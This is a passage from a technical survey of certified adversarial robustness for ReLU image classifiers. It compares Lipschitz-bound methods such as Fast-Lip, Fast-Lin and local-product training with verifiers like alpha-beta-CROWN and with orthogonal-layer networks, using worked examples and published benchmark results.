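In a ball of radius 0.5 around $t=0$, the neuron's input lies between 2 and 6, so the neuron is always on. The two paths cancel, the slope is zero, and the lemma certifies the whole ball. But if interval arithmetic proves only that the input lies between −1 and 9, the neuron counts as unstable, a slope of −4 cannot be ruled out, and the certified radius from this ball shrinks to 0.25.

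Exact limits for each neuron do not determine which neurons can be on together. In the three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 3 receive opposite inputs, so they cannot both be on, but fast methods allow this combination once a ball is wide enough for both to switch. With the original weights, this does not loosen the certificate. If we change neuron 3's output weight from 2 to −1, every slope that actually occurs has l1 norm 2, but the impossible patterns with both neurons on have norm 4. In a ball of radius 0.8, treating the neurons as independent therefore reduces $m/L$ from 0.5 to 0.25.

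Methods that bound the slope entry by entry, such as Fast-Lip, can also take each entry from a different pattern. In the original example at radius 0.4, this raises the bound from 2 to 3. The bound can be much looser in wide layers. Consider 1,024 inputs and 1,024 unstable neurons, with random first-layer weights of $+1$ or $-1$ and output weights of 1. For each input, at least 512 neurons have first-layer weights of the same sign. Switching on only those neurons gives that input's entry an absolute value of at least 512, so the entrywise bound on the l1 norm is at least $1{,}024 \times 512 \approx 524{,}000$. But the weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 64 and the vector of switches has an l2 norm of at most 32, so the slope's l2 norm is at most about 2,048. Its l1 norm is at most 32 times that, or about 65,500. The entrywise bound is therefore at least about eight times too high.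 This is only a rough guide to real networks, because trained weights are not random and usually only some neurons are unstable.

Multiplying norms layer by layer avoids mixing entries but does not account for how the layers align. In the example, the local product is 4, while the exact Lipschitz constant is 2.

If every neuron is stable throughout the ball, the network is linear there, so the entrywise bounds are exact and dividing by the slope gives a certificate that is loose only because of the cap at $R$. Consistent with this, Han and Kim (2025) identify unstable ReLUs as the main source of approximation error in verification in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*.

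### From slope to radius

Now suppose that $L$ is the exact local Lipschitz constant. A network with one input and one neuron is enough to show what can still go wrong:

$$g(t) = 1 - 4\max(t-0.5,\,0).$$

The margin is 1 from $t=0$ to $t=0.5$, then falls at a rate of 4 and reaches zero at $t=0.75$. It does not fall as $t$ decreases from 0, so the true radius at $t=0$ is 0.75. On a ball of radius $R \le 0.5$ the slope is zero, and the lemma certifies $R$. Any larger ball includes some of the steep part, which makes $L = 4$ and the quotient of margin and $L$ equal to 0.25, so the best certificate is 0.5.

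The lemma charges the steepest slope in the ball for the whole path. At distance 0.75 it allows for a drop of $4 \times 0.75 = 3$, while the margin really drops by 1. RecurJac's integral charges a slope only from the distance at which it first occurs, and it recovers the true radius here. It doesn't help if the steep part comes first. The margin

$$1 - 4\max(t,\,0) + 4\max(t-0.2,\,0)$$

falls from 1 to 0.2 and then stays at 0.2, so no perturbation changes the prediction. But every ball around zero contains the slope −4, and both the lemma and the integral certify only 0.25.

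A Lipschitz constant depends on slopes that raise the margin as well as those that lower it. With a plus sign in front of the 4, $g$ never drops below 1, but the lemma still certifies only 0.5 and the integral 0.75. The same problem occurs in the three-neuron example, where the region beyond the line $x_1+x_2=0$ has slope $(-3,-1)$, whose norm is 4. A perturbation within a ball of radius 0.8 can reach this region only by lowering both inputs by more than 0.7, and lowering them further raises the margin. The region still doubles the exact constant for the ball from 2 to 4, which reduces the quotient from 0.5 to 0.25.

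An exact local Lipschitz constant gives the true robustness radius only if the margin falls at the steepest rate in the ball all the way to the nearest decision boundary. The three-neuron example meets this condition for balls of radius 0.5 to 0.75. The margin's gradient is $(0,2)$ straight down from $x_0$ until the margin reaches zero, and no gradient in the ball has a larger norm.

### Bounding the margin directly

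One can avoid the division altogether by bounding the margin itself over the ball, as Fast-Lin does. For the three-neuron example, let $R$ be between 0.25 and 0.75. Neuron 1 is then always on, neuron 3 is always off, and neuron 2 is unstable with limits $l = 0.5-2R$ and $u = 0.5+2R$. The upper line for neuron 2 has slope

$$s = \frac{u}{u-l} = \frac{0.5+2R}{4R},$$

and since this neuron counts negatively,

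$$g(x) \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2) - s\,(x_1-x_2-l).$$

At $x_0$, the last bracket equals $0.5 - l = 2R$, so the right-hand side is $1.5 - 2Rs = 1.25 - R$. The right-hand side has coefficients $1-s$ and $1+s$, with l1 norm 2, so it falls by at most $2R$ from this value within the ball. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $1.25 - 3R$, which is positive for $R < 5/12 \approx 0.417$. Fast-Lin cannot certify a larger radius for this input.

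| Method | Slope bound | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global product of norms | 8 | 0.125 |
| Local product of norms | 4 | 0.25 |
| Entrywise limits (Fast-Lip) | 3 | 1/3 |
| Direct linear bound (Fast-Lin) | none | 5/12 |
| Exact local constant | 2 | 0.5 |
| True radius | | 0.5 |

Fast-Lin does better than Fast-Lip because it keeps the two coefficients together, so it cannot combine the largest first entry with the largest second entry. It does worse than the exact constant because a slope bound always starts from the known margin of 1 at $x_0$, while Fast-Lin's line is too low even there, at $1.25 - R$.

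In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, the direct bound is better. The upper line meets the ReLU at the edge of the ball, so the direct bound is $1 - 4(R-0.5)$. It certifies the true radius, 0.75, while the lemma with the exact constant certifies only 0.5. Neither approach is therefore always better with linear relaxations. If both calculations are exact, the direct one certifies a radius at least as large, because the smallest margin in each ball determines the true radius.

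### How large was the gap in practice?

Weng and colleagues measured these differences in 2018. They averaged certified radii over 100 test images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. The exact radii come from Reluplex, which could handle only the small networks. These are their l-infinity results:

| Data and hidden layers | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear programs | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
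| MNIST, 1 of 20 neurons | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 2 of 20 | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST, 1 of 1,024 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | – | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 2 of 1,024 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | – | 0.1484 |
| MNIST, 3 of 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | – | – | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 of 2,048 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | – | – | 0.0187 |

In the first row, solving linear programs raises the average certified radius only from Fast-Lin's 0.0309 to 0.0319, while the exact average is 0.0777. Most of the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the exact one therefore comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds, and a better solver for the same relaxation cannot remove that part.

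Fast-Lip's average radius is too small by a factor of 2.9 in the first row and 4.8 in the second. Errors in its slope bound probably explain only part of this. Jordan and Dimakis compared Fast-Lip with exact constants on small digit networks and found that its bound was 63% too high on average. An error of that size can shrink the radius by a factor of at most about 1.6, so the rest would come from the step from slope to radius. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because their networks and test points were different.

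Depth loosens Fast-Lip's bounds more than Fast-Lin's. On the MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin's radius is 1.2 times Fast-Lip's with one hidden layer and 3.1 times with three. On the CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lin's radius is about 13 times Fast-Lip's, and the attack distance is about 270 times Fast-Lip's radius and 21 times Fast-Lin's. Some of the gap between the attack distance and the certified radii may be due to the attack, which overestimated the true radius by 4% and 19% on the two small networks. RecurJac's gains over Fast-Lip on MNIST networks were far too small to close such a gap.

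On the MNIST network with three hidden layers, the global product of norms certified 0.177 for l2 perturbations, nearly as much as Fast-Lin's 0.189 and well above Fast-Lip's 0.065. Here, taking the largest value of each entry separately, as Fast-Lip does, loosened the certificate more than ignoring the input's location and the alignment of the layers, as the global product does.

For l1 perturbations, Fast-Lip gave the best certificates on networks with one hidden layer. With 20 hidden neurons, its average radius was 4.86, compared with 3.93 for Fast-Lin and 4.68 for the most computationally intensive version of the linear programs. With 1,024 neurons, it was 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a less intensive version of the linear programs. Mixing entries doesn't loosen the bound in this norm, and Fast-Lip still has the advantage of starting from the exact margin. With a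 second hidden layer, Fast-Lin again gave larger average radii than Fast-Lip, at 2.86 against 2.81 on the small network and 2.60 against 2.26 on the large one.

### A limit from piecewise linearity

All these losses depend on the network as well as the method. Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that, for some decision boundaries, no piecewise linear network has exact Lipschitz certificates against l2 perturbations.

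The points whose true radius is exactly $\varepsilon$ form a parallel flat surface next to a flat part of the decision boundary and an arc around a corner. With a global Lipschitz constant $K$, a point is certified at radius $\varepsilon$ if its margin is at least $\varepsilon K$, so the edge of the certified set is a level curve of the margin. In a ReLU network, this curve consists of straight pieces and cannot follow the arc exactly.

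Leino's example is a two-class network with the score difference $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which is negative in one quadrant and positive in the other three. The Lipschitz constant of this difference is exactly 1. At the point $(a,a)$, with $a>0$, the margin is $a$, so the certified radius is also $a$. The nearest point of the decision boundary is the corner at the origin, so the true radius is $a\sqrt2$. The certified radius is therefore 29% smaller than the true one, even though the Lipschitz constant is exact. With $d$ inputs and the score difference $\max(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, the true radius at $(a,\dots,a)$ is $\sqrt d$ times the certified one.

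To see how many points such a corner affects, Leino considers the cube of side $\varepsilon$ opposite the corner. The simple network certifies none of its interior at radius $\varepsilon$, but only the points within distance $\varepsilon$ of the corner are really that close to the decision boundary. They make up a fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)\,2^d}$$

of the cube's volume, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions this is 79%. In ten dimensions it is only 0.25%, so almost every point in the cube is robust but uncertified. The calculation concerns volume, not data. It matters for a trained network only if the decision boundary has sharp corners near the inputs one wants to certify.

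Leino makes assumptions that favour the certificate, namely that the Lipschitz constant is exact and that training can produce any piecewise linear function with the given decision boundary. Using the exact local constant does not remove the limit. In a piecewise linear network, that constant can take only finitely many values. If it is the same at every point at distance $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, the argument for the global constant applies. If it varies, it must jump somewhere, and the certified radius jumps with it, but the true radius stays at $\varepsilon$.

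Fast-Lin does not have exactly the same limitation for l2, although Leino suggests it does. In the three-neuron example, its lower bound on the margin contains the term $R\sqrt{2+2s^2}$, where $s$ changes with the position of the input. The edge of its certified set can therefore curve, but it does not necessarily follow the correct curve.

The argument also does not apply to the l-infinity norm. An l-infinity ball is a cube, so the points at a fixed distance from a piecewise linear boundary again form flat pieces. The distance to the boundary is then a piecewise linear function, which a ReLU network can represent exactly.

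Leino proves that Lipschitz certificates can be exact for every decision boundary if the functions need not be piecewise linear. Let the predicted class have the score $d(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and let every other class have the score zero. The predictions stay the same, and every difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For two points with the same label, this holds because their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between the points. For two points with different labels, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so $d(x)+d(x')\le\|x-x'\|$. The lemma therefore certifies the true radius, $d(x)$, using only a global Lipschitz constant.

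The theorem covers Lipschitz functions in general, and the distance function it uses is curved but not smooth everywhere. Leino nonetheless recommends designing smooth activation functions, because they let the level curves bend around corners. The proof gives no efficient way to find such a network, because computing $d(x)$ means computing the true radius, the hard problem certificates are supposed to avoid.

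A ReLU network can also approximate an arc with many short pieces. In a two-dimensional test, Leino placed two classes around a corner so that a radius of 0.5 was certifiable in principle for every point. Two hidden neurons were enough to represent the ideal decision boundary, but of the trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 neurons, only the largest certified nearly all the data. This hundredfold difference is probably due more to training than to a need for so many neurons. Adding the term $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ to $\max(x_1,\,x_2)$ leaves the boundary and the Lipschitz constant unchanged, but raises the smallest ratio of certified to true radius around the corner from 0.71 to 0.92.

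High-dimensional corners may need many more pieces. Leino also points out that training favors rounded level curves only near training points. A test point near another corner may then remain uncertified even if the network classifies it correctly and robustly.

### Current verifiers

The strongest verifiers today bound the network's output directly and reduce the remaining error by splitting cases. The best known, alpha-beta-CROWN, grew out of CROWN. It first computes a linear lower bound on the margin, using gradient ascent to choose the slopes of the lines that bound each unstable neuron's output from below. If the margin's lower bound is still negative, it splits unstable neurons into on and off cases and adds the resulting inequalities to the calculation. It also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states.

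The three-neuron example needs one split, on whether neuron 2 is on. At radius 0.45, the linear lower bound on the margin is $1.25 - 3\times0.45 = -0.1$, which is too low to certify the ball. Changing neuron 2's lower line does not help, because its weight is negative and the bound uses only its upper line. If neuron 2 is on, the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1 in the ball. If it is off, the margin is $x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, and the same split certifies every radius below the true one.

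Zhang's team has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports the team's fourth consecutive win. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) again ranks the team's verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The next results are due in July 2026, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026).

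Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that the prediction stays the same within a given radius of one image. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Seven tools took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. The top six bound the sets of values that neurons and outputs can take, and Lipschitz bounds do not appear in their descriptions. The competition therefore does not show how Lipschitz bounds would perform on these tasks.

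Direct verification also leaves large gaps on networks not trained to be verifiable. Han and Kim ran alpha-beta-CROWN on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, allowing l-infinity perturbations of $2/255$ and 300 seconds per image. On the smallest network, a strong attack left 63% of all test images correctly classified, and the verifier proved robustness for 37% of the images tested. On a larger network, the attack left 74% correctly classified, but the verifier proved only 1.5% robust. On a network with 17 million parameters, it proved 0.2% robust. Some images in these gaps may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, but the verifier could not settle those cases in the time allowed.

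Han and Kim also report l-infinity local Lipschitz constants for three versions of the smallest network, which differ in how they were trained:

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| For certification | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial, with some ReLUs made linear | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

As expected, the verifier succeeded more often on the networks with smaller constants, but three networks are little evidence for a general rule. The shortcut for whole score vectors could certify the same radius from the slope for images with a margin above $2L\times 2/255$, which is about 1.03 for the first network and 0.26 for the third. The paper does not report how many images have margins that large, so the verified accuracies cannot be compared with slope-based ones.

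### What a slope bound still offers

A verifier returns yes or no for one input and one radius, so finding the largest certifiable radius takes repeated runs. A slope bound gives a radius directly, although improving a local certificate still means trying several balls. A global bound requires almost no extra computation per input because, as Leino notes, one computes the constant once after training, and each new input then needs only its scores. This can matter when a system must decide immediately whether to trust a prediction.

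A local slope bound can also serve several inputs. If $L$ bounds the slope throughout $B_p(x,R)$, any other point $y$ in the ball has a certified radius of at least

$$\min\Big\{R-\|y-x\|_p,\ \frac{m(y)}{L}\Big\},$$

provided that $m(y)$ is positive. In the three-neuron example, a ball of radius 0.7 around $x_0$ has $L=2$. The point $(1.1,\,0.6)$ is 0.1 away and has margin 1.2, so the formula certifies 0.6, which is its true radius. A yes-or-no proof for the ball around $x_0$ can cover a radius of at most 0.5, because the prediction changes beyond that. Without a new run, it guarantees only 0.4 around the second point.

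Besides certifying predictions, slope bounds limit how much a score can change between any two inputs in the ball. This is useful when the output is a quantity, such as a price or a steering angle, that should change only slightly when the input changes slightly. If another component processes the output, the product of its Lipschitz constant and the network's bounds that of the combined system, by the composition rule that Luo and colleagues prove. This bound may be loose, but computing it doesn't require a new analysis of the combined system.

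Changing the biases in the last layer, for instance to make a classifier predict one class less often, does not change any slope. The old Lipschitz bound therefore still holds, and only the margins need updating. A verifier that has proved a particular margin positive would have to check whether its proof still holds, and may have to run again.

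## Can a network be trained so that its local bound is tight?

Most of the bounds so far are for networks trained without regard to certification, and a better bounding method alone is not enough for these networks. The shortcut for whole score vectors certifies an l2 radius $\varepsilon$ only when the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L$. Research on CIFAR-10 mostly reports the radius $36/255 \approx 0.141$, which requires a margin above about $0.2L$. Huang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had a local product of 481 million, so it would need a margin of about 96 million. Adversarial training reduced the local product to 18,500, which still requires a margin of about 3,700. That network classified 71% of the test images correctly under an attack, but the bound certified none of them. Alpha-beta-CROWN also certified no images on a similar adversarially trained network.

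Training has to raise the margin relative to the bound $L$, because a smaller $L$ alone does not guarantee larger certified radii. For example, halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves every slope but also halves every margin, so the radii stay the same. The usual method is to include both the margin and the bound in the loss.

### Training on worst-case scores

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, changes the scores before computing the loss. For an image with label $y$ and scores $z_j$, it uses

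$$z^*_y = z_y, \qquad z^*_j = z_j + \sqrt2\,\varepsilon L \quad (j\neq y).$$

If class $y$ still has the highest score, the network classifies the image correctly and the certificate covers the radius $\varepsilon$. Minimizing the ordinary cross-entropy loss on $z^*$ therefore trains the network for certified accuracy.

Gradient descent can lower $L$ only if $L$ is differentiable. The product of spectral norms is differentiable almost everywhere. If $v$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u$ is the direction of $Wv$, then $\|W\| = u^\top W v$, and the gradient with respect to $W$ is $uv^\top$. Power iteration finds both vectors. Because the weights change little between training steps, it can start from the previous step's vectors and typically needs only one to ten iterations.

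GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, leaves the scores unchanged and adds a class meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest of the raised rival scores. If the scores are $(5,3,0)$, the first class is correct and $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon L = 1$, Lipschitz-margin training computes its loss from $(5,4,1)$ and GloRo from $(5,3,0,4)$. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, Lipschitz-margin training certified 38.1% of CIFAR-10 test images and GloRo certified 49.3%, on networks with the same layers. Both methods use a global bound, so the difference probably comes from the loss and its tuning.

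### Earlier uses of local information

Box-constrained propagation (BCP), by Lee, Lee and Park (2020), combines a global bound with interval arithmetic. The product of norms up to the last hidden layer confines that layer's outputs to a ball, and interval arithmetic confines them to a box. BCP computes the lowest margin over the points that lie in both.

In the three-neuron example, the first matrix has spectral norm 2, so an l2 perturbation of size $R$ keeps the hidden outputs within a ball of radius $2R$ around their values at $x_0$, $(1.5, 0.5, 0)$. The output weights $(1,-1,2)$ have length $\sqrt6$, so using this ball alone, the margin can fall by at most $2\sqrt6\,R$. This certifies a radius of 0.204, the same as the global product. The box also keeps neuron 3 at zero and limits the change in each of the other two outputs to $\sqrt2\,R$. The margin can now fall by at most $2\sqrt2\,R$,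 which raises the certified radius to 0.354. BCP still certifies less than the local product, which gave 0.5, because its ball uses the norm of the full first matrix, including the row of the neuron that is off.

Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained for a different purpose, to help an exact verifier that has to split unstable neurons into cases. They added a penalty for instability to adversarial training. For a neuron with pre-activation limits $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

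$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

The product $l\,u$ is negative only if the neuron is unstable, so lowering the penalty pushes the neuron to be always on or always off. Huang and colleagues adapted the method to l2 perturbations and verified the result with alpha-beta-CROWN, which certified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images. This was close to BCP's figure, but verification took about 150 GPU hours. Their own method took seven minutes for the whole test set.

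Croce and colleagues aimed at the single-region certificate. Their loss penalizes both of its distances, to the nearest region edge and to the linear classifier's decision boundary, when they fall below chosen thresholds:

$$\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_{\text{edge}}(x)}{\gamma_1}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_{\text{dec}}(x)}{\gamma_2}\Big).$$

In practice, they average the first term over several of the nearest edges. In the three-neuron example with both thresholds at 0.5, the input $x_0$ incurs a penalty of 0.5 because an edge is 0.25 away, and no penalty for the decision boundary, which is 0.5 away. This training gave the traffic-sign network regions large enough for exact radii on almost all test images.

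### Training on the local product

Huang and colleagues say they were the first to train on a local Lipschitz bound. They replace $L$ in the worst-case scores with their local product and use interval arithmetic to find the neurons whose rows and columns they can delete. Training can then change which neurons stay constant, and in particular can fix the ones whose rows and columns contribute most to the bound.

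An ordinary ReLU is constant only when it is off. To let strongly active neurons be constant as well, Huang and colleagues clip each ReLU at a threshold $\theta$ that the network learns:

$$\min\big(\max(z,0),\,\theta\big).$$

A neuron whose lower limit is at least $\theta$ outputs $\theta$ throughout the ball, so it drops out of the bound like a neuron that is always off.

In the three-neuron example with l2 perturbations, clipping can shrink or enlarge the certified radius, depending on which neuron is clipped. Clipping neuron 1 at 0.7 makes it constant in a ball of radius 0.5 and lowers the slope bound from 2 to $\sqrt2$. But neuron 1 supports the predicted class, so the margin at $x_0$ falls from 1 to 0.2, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.14. Neuron 2 counts against the predicted class, so clipping it at 0.1 raises the margin to 1.4, and the certified radius grows to 0.7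 even with the old slope bound of 2. Training therefore has to find thresholds that, like the one for neuron 2, enlarge the certified radius.

A sparsity loss encourages more neurons to be constant. It adds

$$\max(0,\,u_i) + \max(0,\,\theta_i - l_i)$$

for each neuron $i$. No neuron can bring both terms to zero, since it would have to be always off and always clipped. Huang and colleagues give the second term a tenth of the weight of the first. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small weight on the whole loss raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, and a weight ten times larger reduced it to 19.8%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they set the weight to zero, so the sparsity loss contributed nothing to the gains there.

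Power iteration becomes more expensive because every image deletes different rows and columns. The vectors from the previous batch belong to other images and make poor starting points. Huang and colleagues therefore store a vector for every image and layer and reuse it the next time the image comes up. They compared this with starting from random vectors on CIFAR-10:

| Starting vectors | Iterations | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
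|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Stored | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

The norm estimated after two iterations from a random start can be far too small, in which case the loss rewards the network for invalid certificates.

The training radius rises from zero to 0.155 over 400 epochs, ending about 10% above the certified radius. Over the same period, the loss shifts from the ordinary scores to the worst-case scores.

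### What the local bound gained

All the networks in this table have six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the certified radius is 36/255 in l2:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GloRo | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Local product | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| GloRo, MaxMin | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
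| Orthogonal layers, MaxMin | 75.3% | 67.7% | 59.2% |
| Local product, MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

The last three networks use MaxMin instead of ReLU. Huang and colleagues clip the larger value of each sorted pair from above and the smaller from below, so that these outputs can also be constant.

The 54.3% is the best of three training runs, which averaged 54.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gain over BCP is larger than the variation between runs. Most of that gain depends on training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied their bound to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. The local product was 2% below the global one on that network, compared with 15% below (6.68 against 7.89) on the network trained with the local bound.

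Even so, the global product certifies 51.0% of the images on the network trained with the local bound. Another 35.2% are already ruled out because the network misclassifies them or an attack succeeds. Certification therefore takes little computation, because only the remaining 13.8% need the local bound. It adds 3.3 percentage points to the certified total, and its power iteration took 137 steps on average in the second-to-last layer.

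On Tiny-ImageNet the gains were small. With ReLUs, certified accuracy rose from 20.0% for BCP to 20.7%, and with MaxMin it rose from 22.4% for GloRo to 23.4%. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, combining the local product with GloRo's loss raised certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%. The extra computation slows training considerably. An epoch on the CIFAR-10 network took 70 seconds, compared with 26 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo.

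### Making unstable neurons linear

A neuron whose slope never changes causes no error in a bound, whatever the slope is. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions $\gamma z + \omega$, where $\gamma$ and $\omega$ are learned in training. Chen and colleagues chose neurons that were often unstable but seemed unimportant for accuracy. In their October 2025 paper on Lipschitz-aware grafting, Han and Kim instead choose the neurons that influence the bound most.

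They start from an adversarially trained network and work backwards from the last hidden layer. In that layer they select the neurons that are unstable for the most inputs. In each earlier layer they score every neuron by the largest value of

$$|w|\,(u-l),$$

where $w$ is its weight to a neuron already selected in the next layer. They graft the highest-scoring 15% of neurons, drawn from the 80% that are most often unstable, and then continue adversarial training. An optional slope loss pushes the remaining unstable neurons towards being always on or always off. (The printed formula is lowest at slope 0 and highest at slope 1, so it would push them all off. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a preference for both ends.)

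The table shows the share of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for which alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness against l-infinity perturbations of $2/255$. The version with slope loss also penalizes large weights and removes the smallest ones.

| Network | Before grafting | Chen and colleagues | Han and Kim | With slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 36.7% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Larger | 1.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% | 50.6% |
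| 17 million parameters | 0.2% | 9.4% | 32.3% | 51.4% |

These gains are large, but they come with lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 89.6% to 68.9% on the largest network while the share of unstable neurons fell from 17.3% to 1.2%. On the smallest network, two recent methods of specialized certified training did better, reaching 57.0% and 58.3% with about the same ordinary accuracy. This training took about three hours, compared with 39 minutes for grafting without the slope loss. On MNIST, Han and Kim's selection with the slope loss reached only 81.8%, while Chen and colleagues' selection with the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues reached 95.3%.

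It is less clear how much the choice of neurons matters. On the smallest network, grafting the neurons with the lowest scores gave 51.7%, only three images fewer than grafting those with the highest. But on the larger network, when both methods used the same slope loss, Han and Kim's selection gave 50.6% and Chen and colleagues' gave 45.4%.

The method's theoretical support is weaker than its empirical support. Han and Kim state in a lemma that grafting an unstable ReLU with a slope of at most 1 never increases the l-infinity local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the exact constant. For example, the function $\max(z,0) - \max(-z,0)$ equals $z$ and has constant 1. Replacing the first ReLU with $z$ raises the slope to 2 for negative $z$, because both neurons are now active there.

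### Networks with a built-in constant

One can also build a network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, instead of computing a bound and penalizing it. The key component is an orthogonal matrix $W$, which satisfies $W^\top W = I$. It preserves the length of every vector, since $\|Wx\|_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|_2^2$. It therefore stretches all directions equally, so misalignment between layers cannot loosen the product of norms.

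Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the orthogonality constraint. Some add a penalty such as $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most write the matrix as a function of free parameters. For example, the Cayley transform takes any matrix $\theta$, forms $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ and returns $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, which is always orthogonal. A third group changes the optimizer so that every step keeps the matrix orthogonal.

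*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses matrices of the form $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$, which reflect some directions and leave the rest unchanged. Its loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins, so training concentrates on the others. The paper reports the best certified accuracy at the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

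*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) belongs to the third group. Its optimizer multiplies each weight matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, which is a rotation. The steps are so small that the identity plus the next two to four terms of the power series usually approximate the exponential well enough. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated error. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, each block rotates the channels, shifts some of them by one pixel and undoes the rotation. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels.

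The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model. The network size in the first row is calculated from the network's layer dimensions.

| Network | Weights | Generated data | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MaxMin (2021) | 2 million | no | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| Lai and colleagues (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
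| Lai and colleagues (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The LipNeXt results appear to be the highest published at this radius for certificates that hold with certainty. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 35.0% without generated data, compared with 23.4% for the local product with MaxMin. On the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it certifies 41.2%.

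### Why did global constraints overtake local bounds?

In the 2021 comparison on a small network of equal size, the local product with MaxMin scored slightly higher than orthogonal layers, a global constraint, at 60.7% against 59.2%. Global constraints overtook local bounds only as networks and training sets grew.

The choice of orthogonal layer explains little of this. Networks with Cayley layers reached 61.4% certified accuracy in 2021, and the same kind of layer now reaches 77.7% with a newer architecture and loss, 68 million weights and generated data. With that newer setup, seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant all give between 76.4% and 78.3%. The amount of training data makes a large difference. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that, without generated data, further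 enlarging LipNeXt raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted.

A built-in constant suits this kind of growth because it is the same for every image. Training with a local bound requires computing pre-activation limits and norms separately for each image at every step, and storing vectors for each image and layer. The computation and memory grow with both the network and the training set, and generated data multiply the number of images.

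Deleting constant neurons also does little for orthogonal matrices. Take an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix and keep $p$ rows and $q$ columns. The matrix maps the inputs that use only the kept columns to a $q$-dimensional space. If $p+q>n$, this space shares a direction with the $p$-dimensional space of outputs that use only the kept rows. The reduced matrix therefore preserves the length of some nonzero input, and its norm is still exactly 1. The local product cannot improve unless at least $n$ rows and columns are deleted in total, which means about half the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers. Huang and colleagues report removing more than 45% of rows and columns on their networks, which would be slightly too few if the share were the same in every layer.

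Hein and Andriushchenko argued for local bounds because, in their view, a robust classifier is nearly flat around the data and steep between classes. Leino's distance function shows that a robust classifier does not need that shape. Local bounds help when slopes are uneven, and training with a global constraint removes much of the unevenness. It is unknown whether local information would still help networks trained this way with the newer recipe, because the main comparisons in *LipNeXt* include no network trained on a local bound with that recipe.

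### What a built-in constant costs

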